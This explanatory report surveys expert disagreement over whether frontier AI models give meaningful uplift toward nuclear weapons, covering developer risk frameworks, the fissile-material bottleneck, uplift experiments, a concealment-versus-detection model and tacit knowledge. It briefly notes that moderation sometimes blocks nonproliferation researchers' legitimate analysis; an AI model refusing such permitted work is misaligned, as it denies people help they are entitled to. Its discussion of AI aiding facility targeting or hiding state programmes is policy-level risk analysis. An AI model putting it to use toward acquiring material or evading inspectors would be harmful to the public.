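# Do frontier AI models give meaningful help toward nuclear weapons? The expert disagreement

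## What counts as meaningful help toward a nuclear weapon

Large language models answer technical questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long engineering tasks with little supervision. Frontier AI models are general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build them, and each publishes a document listing the catastrophes its models might help someone cause. All three companies' documents have included nuclear weapons at some point.

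Specialists disagree about whether frontier AI models give meaningful help toward nuclear weapons. Some think a model could bring a terrorist group or a government materially closer to a bomb. Others think weapons-usable material is so scarce and closely guarded that a model's advice hardly matters. They also disagree about whether anyone without secret government data can tell who is right. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly due to people using the word "help" to mean different things.

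### Stages and actors

A nuclear weapons effort has four broad stages. The first is deciding to try and committing money and people. The second is obtaining fissile material, meaning plutonium or highly enriched uranium that can sustain the chain reaction in a weapon. The third is weaponization, which turns that material into a working, deliverable weapon, and the fourth is delivering the weapon to its target. The stages overlap in practice, since a government can work on design and missiles while still producing material.

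Each stage breaks down further. *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production* (Stewart, 2024), written for a US research centre on weapons proliferation, lists uranium mining and milling, enrichment, fuel fabrication, reactor operation, reprocessing of spent fuel, weapon design and experiment, and manufacture. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Stewart notes that every step is different and demands a great deal of scientific and engineering know-how. Whether a model can help build a bomb is therefore several questions, which may have different answers.

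What counts as meaningful help also depends on who is asking. A non-state group, such as a terrorist organization, has no industrial base and would have to steal or buy its fissile material. The most it could plausibly attempt is a crude nuclear device, a simple and unreliable explosive. A state without nuclear weapons can build plants, train engineers and buy equipment, but this takes many years, and foreign intelligence services or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) may discover the work. The IAEA's inspections and monitoring, known as safeguards, aim to detect diversion of nuclear material. A state that already has the bomb, such as the United States or Pakistan, has been through every stage. A model could help such a state build more weapons, or better or cheaper ones, but the state already has its own laboratories and secret data.

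### Uplift as a difference

Uplift is the extra ability an actor gains from an AI model beyond what other available tools and sources already give. In its simplest form it is a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(success with the model and everything else) − P(success with everything else)

"Everything else" covers search engines, textbooks, ordinary software and any experts the actor could hire. Both probabilities must refer to the same actor, goal and period. Leaving out the experts inflates the result, especially for a state, which can usually find experts to hire.

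Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting fissile material, a 20% chance of making a working device if it gets the material, and a 50% chance of delivering the device. Its overall chance of success is 1 in 10,000. A model that raises the chance of making a working device to 40% doubles the overall chance to 2 in 10,000, an uplift of 1 in 10,000. From the same numbers, one analyst could report that the risk doubled and another that the change was too small to notice. If the chance of getting material were 1 in 10, the same model would raise the overall chance by a full percentage point, from 1% to 2%.

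Whether the help is meaningful also depends on the size of the harm, so neither way of reporting settles the question. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes estimating "expected" damages, the probability of each harm times its size. By that measure, an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100,000 people adds ten expected deaths per attempt. The number of attempts matters too. The formula takes the decision to try as given, but a model that made a bomb look achievable might lead more groups to try.

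A determined government with enough time may well build a nuclear weapon unaided, so a state's chance of eventual success is a poor measure of meaningful help. Success is better defined as having a working weapon by a given date, before anyone finds out. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly defines the nuclear capability of concern as one that enables, or significantly accelerates, development of or access to a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected".

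The baseline can also change over time. If "everything else" includes last year's models and those of competitors, each new release adds a little and nobody counts the total. Developers deal with this by fixing a date for the baseline. OpenAI measures help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for novel chemical and biological weapons. A company deciding on a single release can still reasonably ask what it adds to the models already in public hands, but a small addition does not show that AI as a whole has made little difference.

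### Correct answers, refusals and saved time

A model can answer nuclear questions correctly without giving any uplift, because the same answers may be available in a library. Stewart asks whether the model has a distinct new role or simply repackages what a user could find online. He applies this test to the most obvious use, asking a model to break a production process into steps and list the materials, equipment and expertise involved. He concludes that books and websites probably cover this already, so the added value is limited and restricting such output would be disproportionate in most cases. A model's high score on a nuclear physics exam is evidence of uplift only if the actor lacked that knowledge and had no other practical way to get it.

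Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and by working with experts, and it is hard to pass on in writing. For example, an experienced machinist can hear that a cut is going wrong, a skill that reading the machine's manual does not teach. Stewart calls tacit knowledge an often essential barrier to a novice attempting a complex task, and he leaves open whether a language model can hold or impart it. Of the uses he considers, troubleshooting seems the most likely way for a model to impart it. A user could describe a fault or upload images and log files for the model to diagnose. OpenAI (2023), in the first version of its framework, gave tacit knowledge as an example of help that would raise a model above the lowest risk level.

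Stewart's question about what is new in a model's output has held up better than the answers he gave in the GPT-4 period, which are partly outdated. He thought models were incapable of functional engineering design, though he warned that such limits might disappear rapidly. Two years later, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model performed long-running software engineering tasks to a high standard.

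A refusal shows that a model's protections worked once. It doesn't show what the model could have done without them, and users do find prompts that get round them. For this reason OpenAI runs its main capability tests on versions of a model that almost never refuse on safety grounds. For nuclear weapons, however, the routine check it describes measures how well its models follow the refusal policy, which is little evidence about uplift. A refusal is not a sign of danger either, as Stewart points out that moderation often stops nonproliferation researchers from getting help with analysing a text.

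A model can also save time on a task that was not holding the actor back. If a programme must wait six years for enough enriched uranium, and its engineers meanwhile need two years for computer modelling, an AI model that cuts the modelling to one year does not bring the first weapon any sooner. This matters because Stewart expected code and simulation to be among the main areas where models could help, and time savings there are easy to demonstrate. The saving counts as uplift if the modelling was the slowest part of the work, or if the actor had nobody who could do it. OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks reflects this idea by referring to the removal of "existing bottlenecks", but the company has published no equivalent for nuclear weapons.

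### How OpenAI moved nuclear risk

Developers turn "meaningful" into a threshold by describing a kind of user and what the model would let that user do. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 tracked all CBRN threats as one category, alongside cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy, on a scale of four levels:

- **Low:** the model is about as useful as existing resources such as textbooks and search engines.
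- **Medium:** it gives meaningfully better help to people who are already experts, so that they can create a known threat.
- **High:** it lets an expert develop a novel threat, or lets anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a CBRN threat.
- **Critical:** it lets anyone create a known threat, lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel one, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention.

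OpenAI promised not to release a model that still rated high after the company had applied its protections. Nuclear risk was on the list, but the thresholds suited biology better and didn't make much sense for nuclear weapons. The scale used an introductory undergraduate biology course as its example of basic training and a biological agent as its example of a highly dangerous threat. OpenAI said the high level called for drastic action especially in biology and chemistry, where the material requirements "are not as onerous".

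In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote the framework and set five criteria that a risk must meet before the company tracks it:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal pathway to severe harm that frontier AI enables.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
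- **Net new:** the same actor could not bring about the outcome, at that scale or cost, with existing tools (those of 2021, for example) and no frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it from following.

OpenAI's list of tracked risks included biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. "Nuclear and Radiological" became a Research Category, which covers areas that do not yet meet the criteria for tracking but where OpenAI sees a potential for severe harm and promises further work on threat models and tests. For tracked risks, OpenAI defines capability levels that require it to have safeguards in place before release. It defines no such levels for nuclear risk and lists only a potential response, which is to heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government.

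OpenAI does not say which criterion nuclear risk fails, but it is most likely measurability, since the harm from a nuclear weapon would be severe and irreversible. OpenAI says that building a working weapon takes considerable secret expertise and faces physical barriers such as access to fissile material, and that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". It also gives two reasons for making an area a Research Category, and only the first fits nuclear weapons: the area needs more work before anyone can measure it rigorously, or it poses no direct risk and could merely undermine other safeguards.

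The remaining two criteria give different results for different actors. No terrorist group has built a nuclear weapon, so doing so with a model's help would be net new, but the physical barriers make that pathway hard to believe. The pathway is easy to believe for a state, but states built the bomb long before language models existed, so a model would have to add something new by making the work faster, cheaper or easier to conceal. OpenAI may also have doubted the pathway's plausibility, since it mentions physical barriers. But if measurability was the main obstacle, OpenAI was admitting through the reclassification that it could not assess the risk from outside government, and the decision is weak evidence that the risk is small.

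### What the 2026 frameworks cover

Google DeepMind has kept nuclear weapons in its voluntary *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The April 17 version defines a single CBRN domain, which covers models that assist in developing, preparing or executing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. The company sets "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to open a path to severe harm, and in this version it added lower "tracked" levels for CBRN risks.

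OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework, but it has added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. California's law counts expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a nuclear weapon as a catastrophic risk if the assistance could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The new document therefore names nuclear risk, but the upper two of its three CBRN tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. For nuclear weapons, OpenAI repeats its 2025 explanation almost word for word and promises more research.

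Anthropic has gone furthest in narrowing its voluntary policy. As the company explained when it strengthened its protections in 2025, an earlier version had a threshold, CBRN-3, for models that could significantly help people with only a basic scientific or technical education make, acquire or use any CBRN weapon. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. Version 3.4 of the policy, effective July 8, 2026, has neither, and its only weapons thresholds are for chemical and biological weapons.

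The policy does not explain the cut, which came with version 3.0 in February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund also found no explanation, but they suggest that Anthropic may have come to think nuclear and radiological risks unlikely to end in catastrophe. Anthropic's own statements offer some support for this. It had earlier written that it was concentrating first on biological weapons because of its assessment of the potential consequences. In its February 2026 Risk Report, it says it prefers to concentrate on a few threats, and ranks them by likely damage, by whether AI plays a clear role beyond that of other technologies, and by whether the scenario holds up when compared with history. Nuclear terrorism would rank high on damage and probably low on the other two criteria. This is an inference, because Anthropic has not applied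 these general criteria to nuclear weapons in the policy itself.

Anthropic still considers nuclear and radiological threats in its separate compliance framework for California's law, which sorts model capabilities into tiers. Its voluntary policy could also cover nuclear weapons indirectly, through a threshold for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields that affect international security. The policy gives weapons development as an example of such a field, but Anthropic's evaluations for that threshold currently cover only AI research.

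## The argument that fissile material, not knowledge, is the obstacle

Many specialists doubt that AI brings a terrorist bomb much closer, and their usual reason is a short argument about non-state groups:

1. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material.
2. A non-state group cannot make that material, so it would have to steal or buy it.
3. The knowledge needed for a crude nuclear device is largely public already.
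4. An AI model supplies only knowledge.

The conclusion is that a model gives such a group little help. Nobody disputes that a weapon needs fissile material, but the rest of the argument is weaker than it looks, mainly because it relies on an unstated assumption that knowledge doesn't help a group get the material.

### Making, buying or stealing the material

Highly enriched uranium and plutonium do not occur in nature, and making them takes an industrial effort. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that making them was probably well beyond any plausible terrorist group. He added that some 90% or more of the work and money in the Manhattan Project, the wartime US programme that built the first atomic bombs, went into the material rather than the bomb itself. The Center for Strategic and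 Budgetary Assessments, a US think tank, considered four ways terrorists might acquire a nuclear weapon and judged making their own fissile material the most difficult and least likely.

Buying fissile material is risky because the buyer can't easily check it or complain if cheated. Popular Science's *Can Terrorists Build the Bomb?* (2005) reports an allegation that Osama bin Laden sought uranium from sellers in Sudan, at a price of $1.5 million for one canister, and that they appear to have cheated him. Stealing the material means getting past armed guards, fortified barriers and cyber defences. For these reasons, Lackner and Kara's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025), a paper for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, describes access to material as the main bottleneck for a non-state group.

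Some experts think AI could eventually weaken this barrier. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, interviewed 32 specialists for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit. Several were seriously concerned that AI combined with advanced manufacturing could make weapons-usable material easier to obtain, especially through secret uranium enrichment. The interviewees also stressed how hard it is to create and maintain a nuclear weapons enterprise. These are opinions about future technology, and they fit a state better than a terrorist group, which would need AI to make up for its lack of a factory as well as engineers. Even *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), a modelling paper that takes AI-assisted proliferation seriously, assumes that "material throughput and physics impose hard stops".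 The claim that non-state groups cannot make their own material still looks sound.

### How much is already public

The best-known evidence that weapon knowledge is within reach of outsiders is the Nth Country Experiment, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, ran from May 1964 to April 1967. The laboratory paid three physicists to design a working nuclear explosive powerful enough to significantly affect a small country's foreign relations. They had just finished their doctorates and had no experience with weapons. They could use only unclassified information, with basic computing and technical support. The work took three person-years over about two and a half calendar years. Livermore's weapons experts apparently judged the design credible, though this is hard to confirm because the US government has released only a heavily redacted summary.

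The experiment covered only design on paper, so the three physicists did not have to obtain material, make parts or hide from the police. Few terrorist groups have members with their training. The experiment is good evidence that secrecy alone won't keep a weapon design from a small team of able physicists, but it is much weaker evidence about anyone else.

Wier and Bunn (2006), in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, reviewed the physics of fission, nuclear materials and weapon design to assess whether terrorists could build a nuclear weapon. They concluded that a nuclear attack might be among the hardest missions a terrorist group could attempt, but that it was potentially within the capabilities of a well-organized and sophisticated one. They saw "few grounds for confidence" that a highly capable group with enough material would fail to use it. Two US nuclear scientists, Zimmerman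 and Lewis, reached a similar view the same year. Waterman (2006) reported for the news agency UPI that they thought a team with the right skills, industrial equipment and highly enriched uranium could build a crude weapon for less than $10 million. They too named getting the material as the most important obstacle.

Some sceptics about nuclear terrorism think expertise is a serious obstacle too. *Nuclear Terrorism*, a 2006 review essay in the *Journal of Conflict Studies*, called the threat of terrorists acquiring both the material and the expertise for a bomb "greatly exaggerated", though it did not dismiss the threat. Nicolò Miotto, writing for the European Leadership Network soon after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, rated the chances as low partly because a nuclear weapon demands sophisticated technical knowledge. Analysts who think a crude device is fairly easy to build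 leave little for an AI model to add, but a model that could supply the expertise would matter more if the sceptics are right.

The recent AI papers add little independent evidence on this point. Lackner and Kara write that a non-state group might be able to build a crude device from public information, citing Wier and Bunn's article from 19 years earlier. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) also identifies material, not hazardous knowledge, as the main bottleneck, but it draws on the same workshops as the Vienna paper. The Forum, an industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, funded those workshops, though Lackner and Kara describe their paper as independent research.

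It is therefore reasonable to treat the knowledge as largely public for a highly capable group. A less capable group may have the same documents but be unable to tell which are right or how to apply them.

### What a bottleneck does to the numbers

Even if every claim about material and public knowledge is true, a model could still give uplift. The table below extends the earlier invented example to compare different kinds of help, leaving out delivery.

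| What the model changes | Chance of getting material | Chance of then building a device | Chance of doing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 20% | 0.02% |
| Doubles the chance of building a device | 0.1% | 40% | 0.04% |
| Makes building a device certain | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Doubles the chance of getting material | 0.2% | 20% | 0.04% |
| Doubles both chances | 0.2% | 40% | 0.08% |

As before, doubling the group's chance of building a device doubles the risk, but the risk stays small. Even perfect advice on building a device could not raise the group's chance of success above 0.1%, its chance of getting the material, so such advice can multiply the risk by five at most. Help with getting the material could increase the risk by much more. Raising the chance of getting it from 0.1% to 1% would multiply the risk by ten.

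The 20% figure may also be too low for groups capable of getting fissile material. A group able to steal it from a guarded site, or to find a genuine seller, is probably better organized than most, and Wier and Bunn's assessment suggests it would have a fair chance of building a device without help. If that chance were already 80%, perfect advice would raise the overall risk by only a quarter. The groups a model could teach the most are probably also the least likely to get any material.

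Faster design work saves no time if the group is still looking for material. It would save time if the group started designing only after a theft. The authorities would then be searching for the material, so a shorter gap between theft and use could matter a good deal.

The bottleneck argument supports the view that the absolute risk from AI help with weaponization is small. Whether the total risk stays small depends on whether models can also help a group get fissile material.

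### Whether models could help a group get material

In July and October 2025, the Vienna Center and the Forum held workshops with AI developers and nuclear security experts, and they consulted others separately. They deliberately excluded weapon design and asked whether frontier AI could help someone steal the most sensitive category of nuclear material, or sabotage a nuclear facility badly enough to release dangerous amounts of radiation. Sabotage can cause great harm without a bomb, so a group attempting it does not need to obtain fissile material.

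Lackner and Kara report that the experts generally agreed models would help most with choosing a target and planning. The civil nuclear industry publishes a great deal about its sites for regulatory and legal reasons. Most people could not draw useful conclusions from so much scattered technical material, but a model might combine it quickly. The model would still supply only knowledge, as the argument claims, but that knowledge would concern the places where fissile material is kept and would bear directly on the difficulty of obtaining it.

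The experts had doubts about how much this adds. They expected models to speed up and improve existing methods of attack rather than create new ones, so the Forum calls AI a possible "accelerant". Some pointed out that software could already sift large amounts of data before the latest models, so the uplift from those models is uncertain. At the highest-risk sites, an attacker would probably still need physical access. The Forum also notes that nuclear sites use several independent layers of protection, with the strictest around the most sensitive material. These layers make a successful attack unlikely, but small improvements at each layer compound. If a plan had to defeat four independent barriers, raising the chance of defeating each by a fifth would roughly double the overall chance of success. Better information might not help against some barriers, such as an armed response force.

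Both papers assign much of the responsibility for prevention to the nuclear industry and its regulators. The Forum suggests that focusing on testing and strengthening security at nuclear sites may make more sense than focusing on AI capabilities. That would suit the companies behind the Forum, but there are good reasons for it. Anyone can remove the protections from a model whose weights are public, and developers cannot easily isolate dangerous nuclear-security knowledge to block, because much of it applies to any critical infrastructure. Lackner and Kara still want developers to stop their models from reconstructing sensitive information about facilities.

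The workshops predate some important advances. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because it could discover and exploit unknown security flaws in software. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) cite that decision in *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* and warn that AI could expose nuclear staff and facilities to attacks that combine cyber, physical and information methods. A model that can carry out part of an attack supplies labour as well as knowledge, although someone would still have to remove the material from the building. The claim that models offer only knowledge is therefore weaker than it was in 2025.

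The most direct experimental evidence suggests that frontier models give little help so far. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that Amazon ran with the consultancy Nemesys Insights on an unreleased frontier model. The study involved 527 non-experts across the four CBRN fields, including 135 in the nuclear part who had taken at most two courses in nuclear science. Each nuclear participant played a black-market smuggler with a budget of $75,000 and wrote a plan for acquiring nuclear material and moving it across a border. They did not have to plan how to build a weapon.

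Some participants had only internet search, some had the model from the start, and others wrote a plan with search and then revised it with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced. To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. The nuclear plans did not meet that standard, even though experts rated the model's instruction as good as an expert's or better in 26% of the nuclear cases.

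This result deserves some weight because the same method detected uplift for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Amazon then added protections, and the model no longer crossed that threshold when the team retested it. But the standard was strict, and the model could have given some help without meeting it. The study also excluded trained specialists, whom a serious group would try to recruit, and nobody carried out the plans. The lowest of the experts' average estimates of the nuclear plans' chance of success was 8%, which seems high for an amateur with $75,000, so the scores are more useful for comparing plans than for judging real odds.

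### Why other AI-enabled attacks rank higher

Several analysts consider biological, chemical or cyber attacks a more pressing AI risk than nuclear terrorism, mainly because fissile material is hard to obtain. The Forum says that physical barriers and mature security arrangements substantially reduce AI-related risks to nuclear materials and facilities, in contrast with biosecurity and cybersecurity. Miotto also thought language models were more likely to help terrorists with chemical and biological weapons, because nuclear technology is complex and the materials are difficult to get.

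Miotto's historical cases also suggest that lack of knowledge has stopped biological attacks. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, also attempted a biological attack, which Miotto thinks failed mainly because the cult lacked tacit knowledge. A model that could supply such knowledge would remove the main obstacle. Herzog and colleagues note that several developers added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop chemical or biological weapons.

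*Catastrophic AI misuse*, published by 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice on global problems, ranks biological weapons as the most worrying of the new weapons that AI might enable. It does so on grounds of severity, because pathogens replicate and can spread undetected. A crude nuclear device could devastate part of a city, but the damage would not reproduce itself.

Other rankings are less explicit. Casper and colleagues write in the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) that developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. Nuclear attacks are not on that list, which suggests a lower priority but is not an argument for one. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, argues in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* that terrorists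 are most likely to use AI to improve attacks with guns and explosives. Terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with these weapons and have never carried out a nuclear attack.

The evidence for putting biology first is also mixed. In Amazon's experiment, the biological plans showed the least uplift of any field. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, a year-long study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Bajema and Zarka (2025) expected no revolution in any of the three weapons fields they examined. They summarized AI's effect on nuclear weapons as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility" and on biological weapons as "New Efficiencies, Old Hurdles". The case for ranking nuclear terrorism lower therefore rests mostly on how hard fissile material is to get, and much less on evidence that models help more with other weapons.

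## Whether AI could replace weapons expertise or help a state hide a programme

Unlike a terrorist group, a state can make its own fissile material, so the supply of experienced people, the time the work takes and the risk of discovery matter more. AI could plausibly affect all three.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, David Allison and Stephen Herzog make the fullest case that language models may soon substitute for the skilled people a state needs to design a weapon and conceal the work. In their worst case, frontier models rival entire weapon design teams within a few years. Developers could build such a model unintentionally, because the mathematics, coding and scientific reasoning skills they improve for paying customers carry over to weapons work. The European Leadership Network's *The fast and the deadly* (2024) makes the similar but less qualified claim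 that people who lack the knowledge to produce fissile material can acquire the capability with AI's help.

The link between expertise and hiding a programme is less direct. Inspectors concentrate on fissile material because producing it takes large plants or releases detectable emissions, whereas weaponization can happen in small laboratories. Allison and Herzog suggest that simulation could replace some tests that outsiders might notice. With AI and 3D printing, a state could also make parts it would otherwise order abroad, where export controls might catch the purchase. These mechanisms are plausible, but the paper gives no example of a real programme using AI in these ways.

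### A model of hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog turn the argument into a simple model. P(t) stands for proliferators' ability to hide a programme in year t, and D(t) for the ability of inspectors and intelligence services to find it. The difference is the Relative Advantage Index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

In 2025, the starting year, P is 20 and D is 50, so detectors lead by 30 points. The points have no physical meaning. P then follows an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, which represents the limits that materials and physics impose:

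P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here g is the growth rate. D rises in steps, by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7, because detection has historically improved in bursts after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. The index determines the chance that detectors find a secret programme:

Pr(detection) = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

The chance never falls below 10%, however well a state hides. It is about 98% when detectors lead by 10 points, 55% when the two sides are level and 12% when proliferators lead by 10. (An earlier equation in the paper has the opposite sign, which would make programmes easier to find as hiding improved. The paper's results match the version above.)

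The model also needs a rate at which states try. The paper uses λ = 0.05 a year, or one attempt every 20 years across the whole world. The expected number of undetected attempts in a decade adds up the attempt rate times the chance of escaping detection:

R(10) = ∫₀¹⁰ λ(t) × [1 − Pr(detection)] dt

The paper models three growth scenarios. In "Limited AI", language models level off at about the ability of a capable graduate student, and P grows at a rate equivalent to doubling every three years before the ceiling slows it. "Disruptive AI" shortens the doubling time to 25 months, and "Transformative AI" to seven months. The paper runs each scenario again with a detection "moonshot", which combines more precise detectors with three larger upgrades of 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6. It also tests what happens if easier hiding leads more states to try, raising the attempt rate to as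 much as four times its starting value.

| Scenario | When P overtakes D, with ordinary upgrades | Undetected attempts in ten years | With the moonshot | With more attempts | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 6.3 years | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive AI | 4.4 years | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 1.1 years | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

If the expected number of attempts is 0.40, the chance of at least one is 33%; if it is 1.44, the chance is 76%. Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection can contain the risk if AI improves at a moderate pace. If it improves very fast, they think export controls, limits on the spread of model weights and efforts to reduce states' motives for seeking nuclear weapons would achieve more. Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* likewise says that developers' decisions about releasing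 models directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction.

### What drives the result

With a constant attempt rate, the results depend almost entirely on when P overtakes D. Before then, detectors catch nearly every attempt. Soon afterwards they catch only the minimum 10%, so undetected attempts accumulate at 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 a year. Multiplying that rate by the years left in the decade gives 0.17, 0.25 and 0.40 for the three scenarios, almost exactly the paper's figures.

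That date follows from the assumed starting values and growth rates. The 25-month doubling time comes from Moore's Law, the old trend in computer chips, and from the interval between two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and o3. The seven-month figure is how long some AI capabilities have taken to double. A model that becomes twice as good at software does not make an enrichment plant twice as hard to find, and nobody has measured how much AI helps a state hide a nuclear programme.

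The results for the slower scenarios are sensitive to the paper's assumptions. If detectors started at 60 instead of 50, the Limited AI result would fall from 0.17 to about 0.08, while the Transformative AI result would barely change. The moonshot's success in the Limited AI scenario also depends on ending the analysis at ten years. At that point P is 80 and D is 82, and P would overtake D about four months later, but the paper treats that crossing as never happening.

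The table's totals don't measure AI uplift either, because P includes 3D printing and other tools that would improve without AI. Going from Limited to Transformative AI adds 0.23 expected attempts per decade if the attempt rate stays constant. Even the Limited scenario assumes fairly capable models, so the paper has no baseline without AI.

The attempt rate is also a rough judgement. Allison and Herzog assume that about ten technologically advanced states each have a 0.5% chance per year of starting a secret programme. Those states already know how to produce fissile material, so they have the least need for instruction from AI. As a check, the paper counts secret programmes that came to light between 1991 and 2024. Leaving out two that began before 1991 gives a rate of 0.06 a year, but this count omits any that stayed hidden. The 1.44 result is even more speculative because it depends on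 how strongly states would be tempted if programmes were easier to hide, and the paper bases its values for that effect on plausibility rather than precedent.

Allison and Herzog rightly call their index a heuristic, not a predictive tool. It shows that if hiding improves quickly and detection slowly, detection can lose a comfortable lead within a few years. It provides no evidence that AI is improving hiding that quickly.

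### Skills that documents leave out

The main objection to the idea that AI could replace weapons experts concerns tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi's 1995 article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* describes Soviet and British attempts to copy the first American plutonium bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, but the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project, although several British scientists had worked on the original bomb.

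Tacit knowledge explains only part of the delay, since the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article by Dennis in the CIA's journal, gives a clearer example of its effect. The United States set up a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952. Its designers had access to all the written knowledge of the first laboratory, Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed. However, they were trying unfamiliar designs, and a cautious copy of an existing design might have worked.

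Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a programme, but will make it slower, more expensive and more prone to early failure. These problems matter to a state trying to avoid discovery.

Whether a model could supply the missing skills depends on why nobody has written them down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". A model may be able to help with what people simply never recorded, but it cannot give a technician manual skill that comes from practice. Equipment can sometimes replace that skill. Dennis notes that the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, once needed a technician with "golden hands", and laboratories now buy a machine to do it. But many laboratories used that method openly, and a secret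 weapons programme has no similar community to learn from.

Design judgement is also scarce. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed designers at both US weapons laboratories, who insisted that their huge computer programs did not remove the need for human judgement. Dennis writes that turning an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer takes about ten years, and that the United States had only 50 people at that level even at the height of the Cold War. But those designers worked on a sophisticated arsenal, and a first weapon demands less. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

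More recent expert opinion is similar. Specialists interviewed by Bajema and Zarka thought AI was most valuable alongside skilled people who could spot its mistakes. Many observed that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably cannot put the answers into practice. On this view, an experienced state gains more than a beginner, although it needs the help less. These judgements date from 2025. AI's reasoning has improved a great deal since then, but the need for hands-on skill may last until robots can do more of the work, a possibility that Bajema and Zarka raise.

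### Secret data and better mathematics

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and doubts that models have the necessary information. When she criticized Anthropic's nuclear classifier in 2025, she argued that a language model's output depends on its training data, so it could not include nuclear secrets the model never had access to. She also argued that language models fail at basic mathematics, which would be a serious weakness in work that demands precision.

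The point about mathematics is out of date. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, under one researcher, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

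These achievements do not settle the argument about training data. A proof follows from stated assumptions, and a computer can check every step. Weapons work also depends on measurements of how materials behave under extreme conditions and on knowledge of what went wrong in earlier tests, and much of this information is secret. American designers had the best information available and still needed experiments. Dennis reports that 10% to 30% of US nuclear tests checked whether computer programs predicted explosions reliably, and that designers were often happy with a result within 25% of the prediction. Better reasoning can extract more from the available data, but it cannot reliably supply unpublished measurements.

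A model without secret data could still be useful, since the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had no secret data either. A state could also add information that the developer left out. Bajema and Zarka report that technically strong states stand to gain the most, especially if they build custom systems using their own secret data. A state starting its first programme has little such data. Khlaaf's argument is therefore good evidence against a public model giving a beginner a finished, reliable weapon design, but weaker evidence against AI speeding up the work of a competent national laboratory.

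### Whether states could use the help

Even accurate technical help may do little for a badly run programme. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025) divides the spread of a technology into four stages: diffusion, when users gain access to it; adoption, when they put it to regular use; integration, when they rebuild existing systems around it; and stabilization, when other states respond with measures that limit its effects. Montgomery expects obstacles at every stage to keep AI's net effect on proliferation small.

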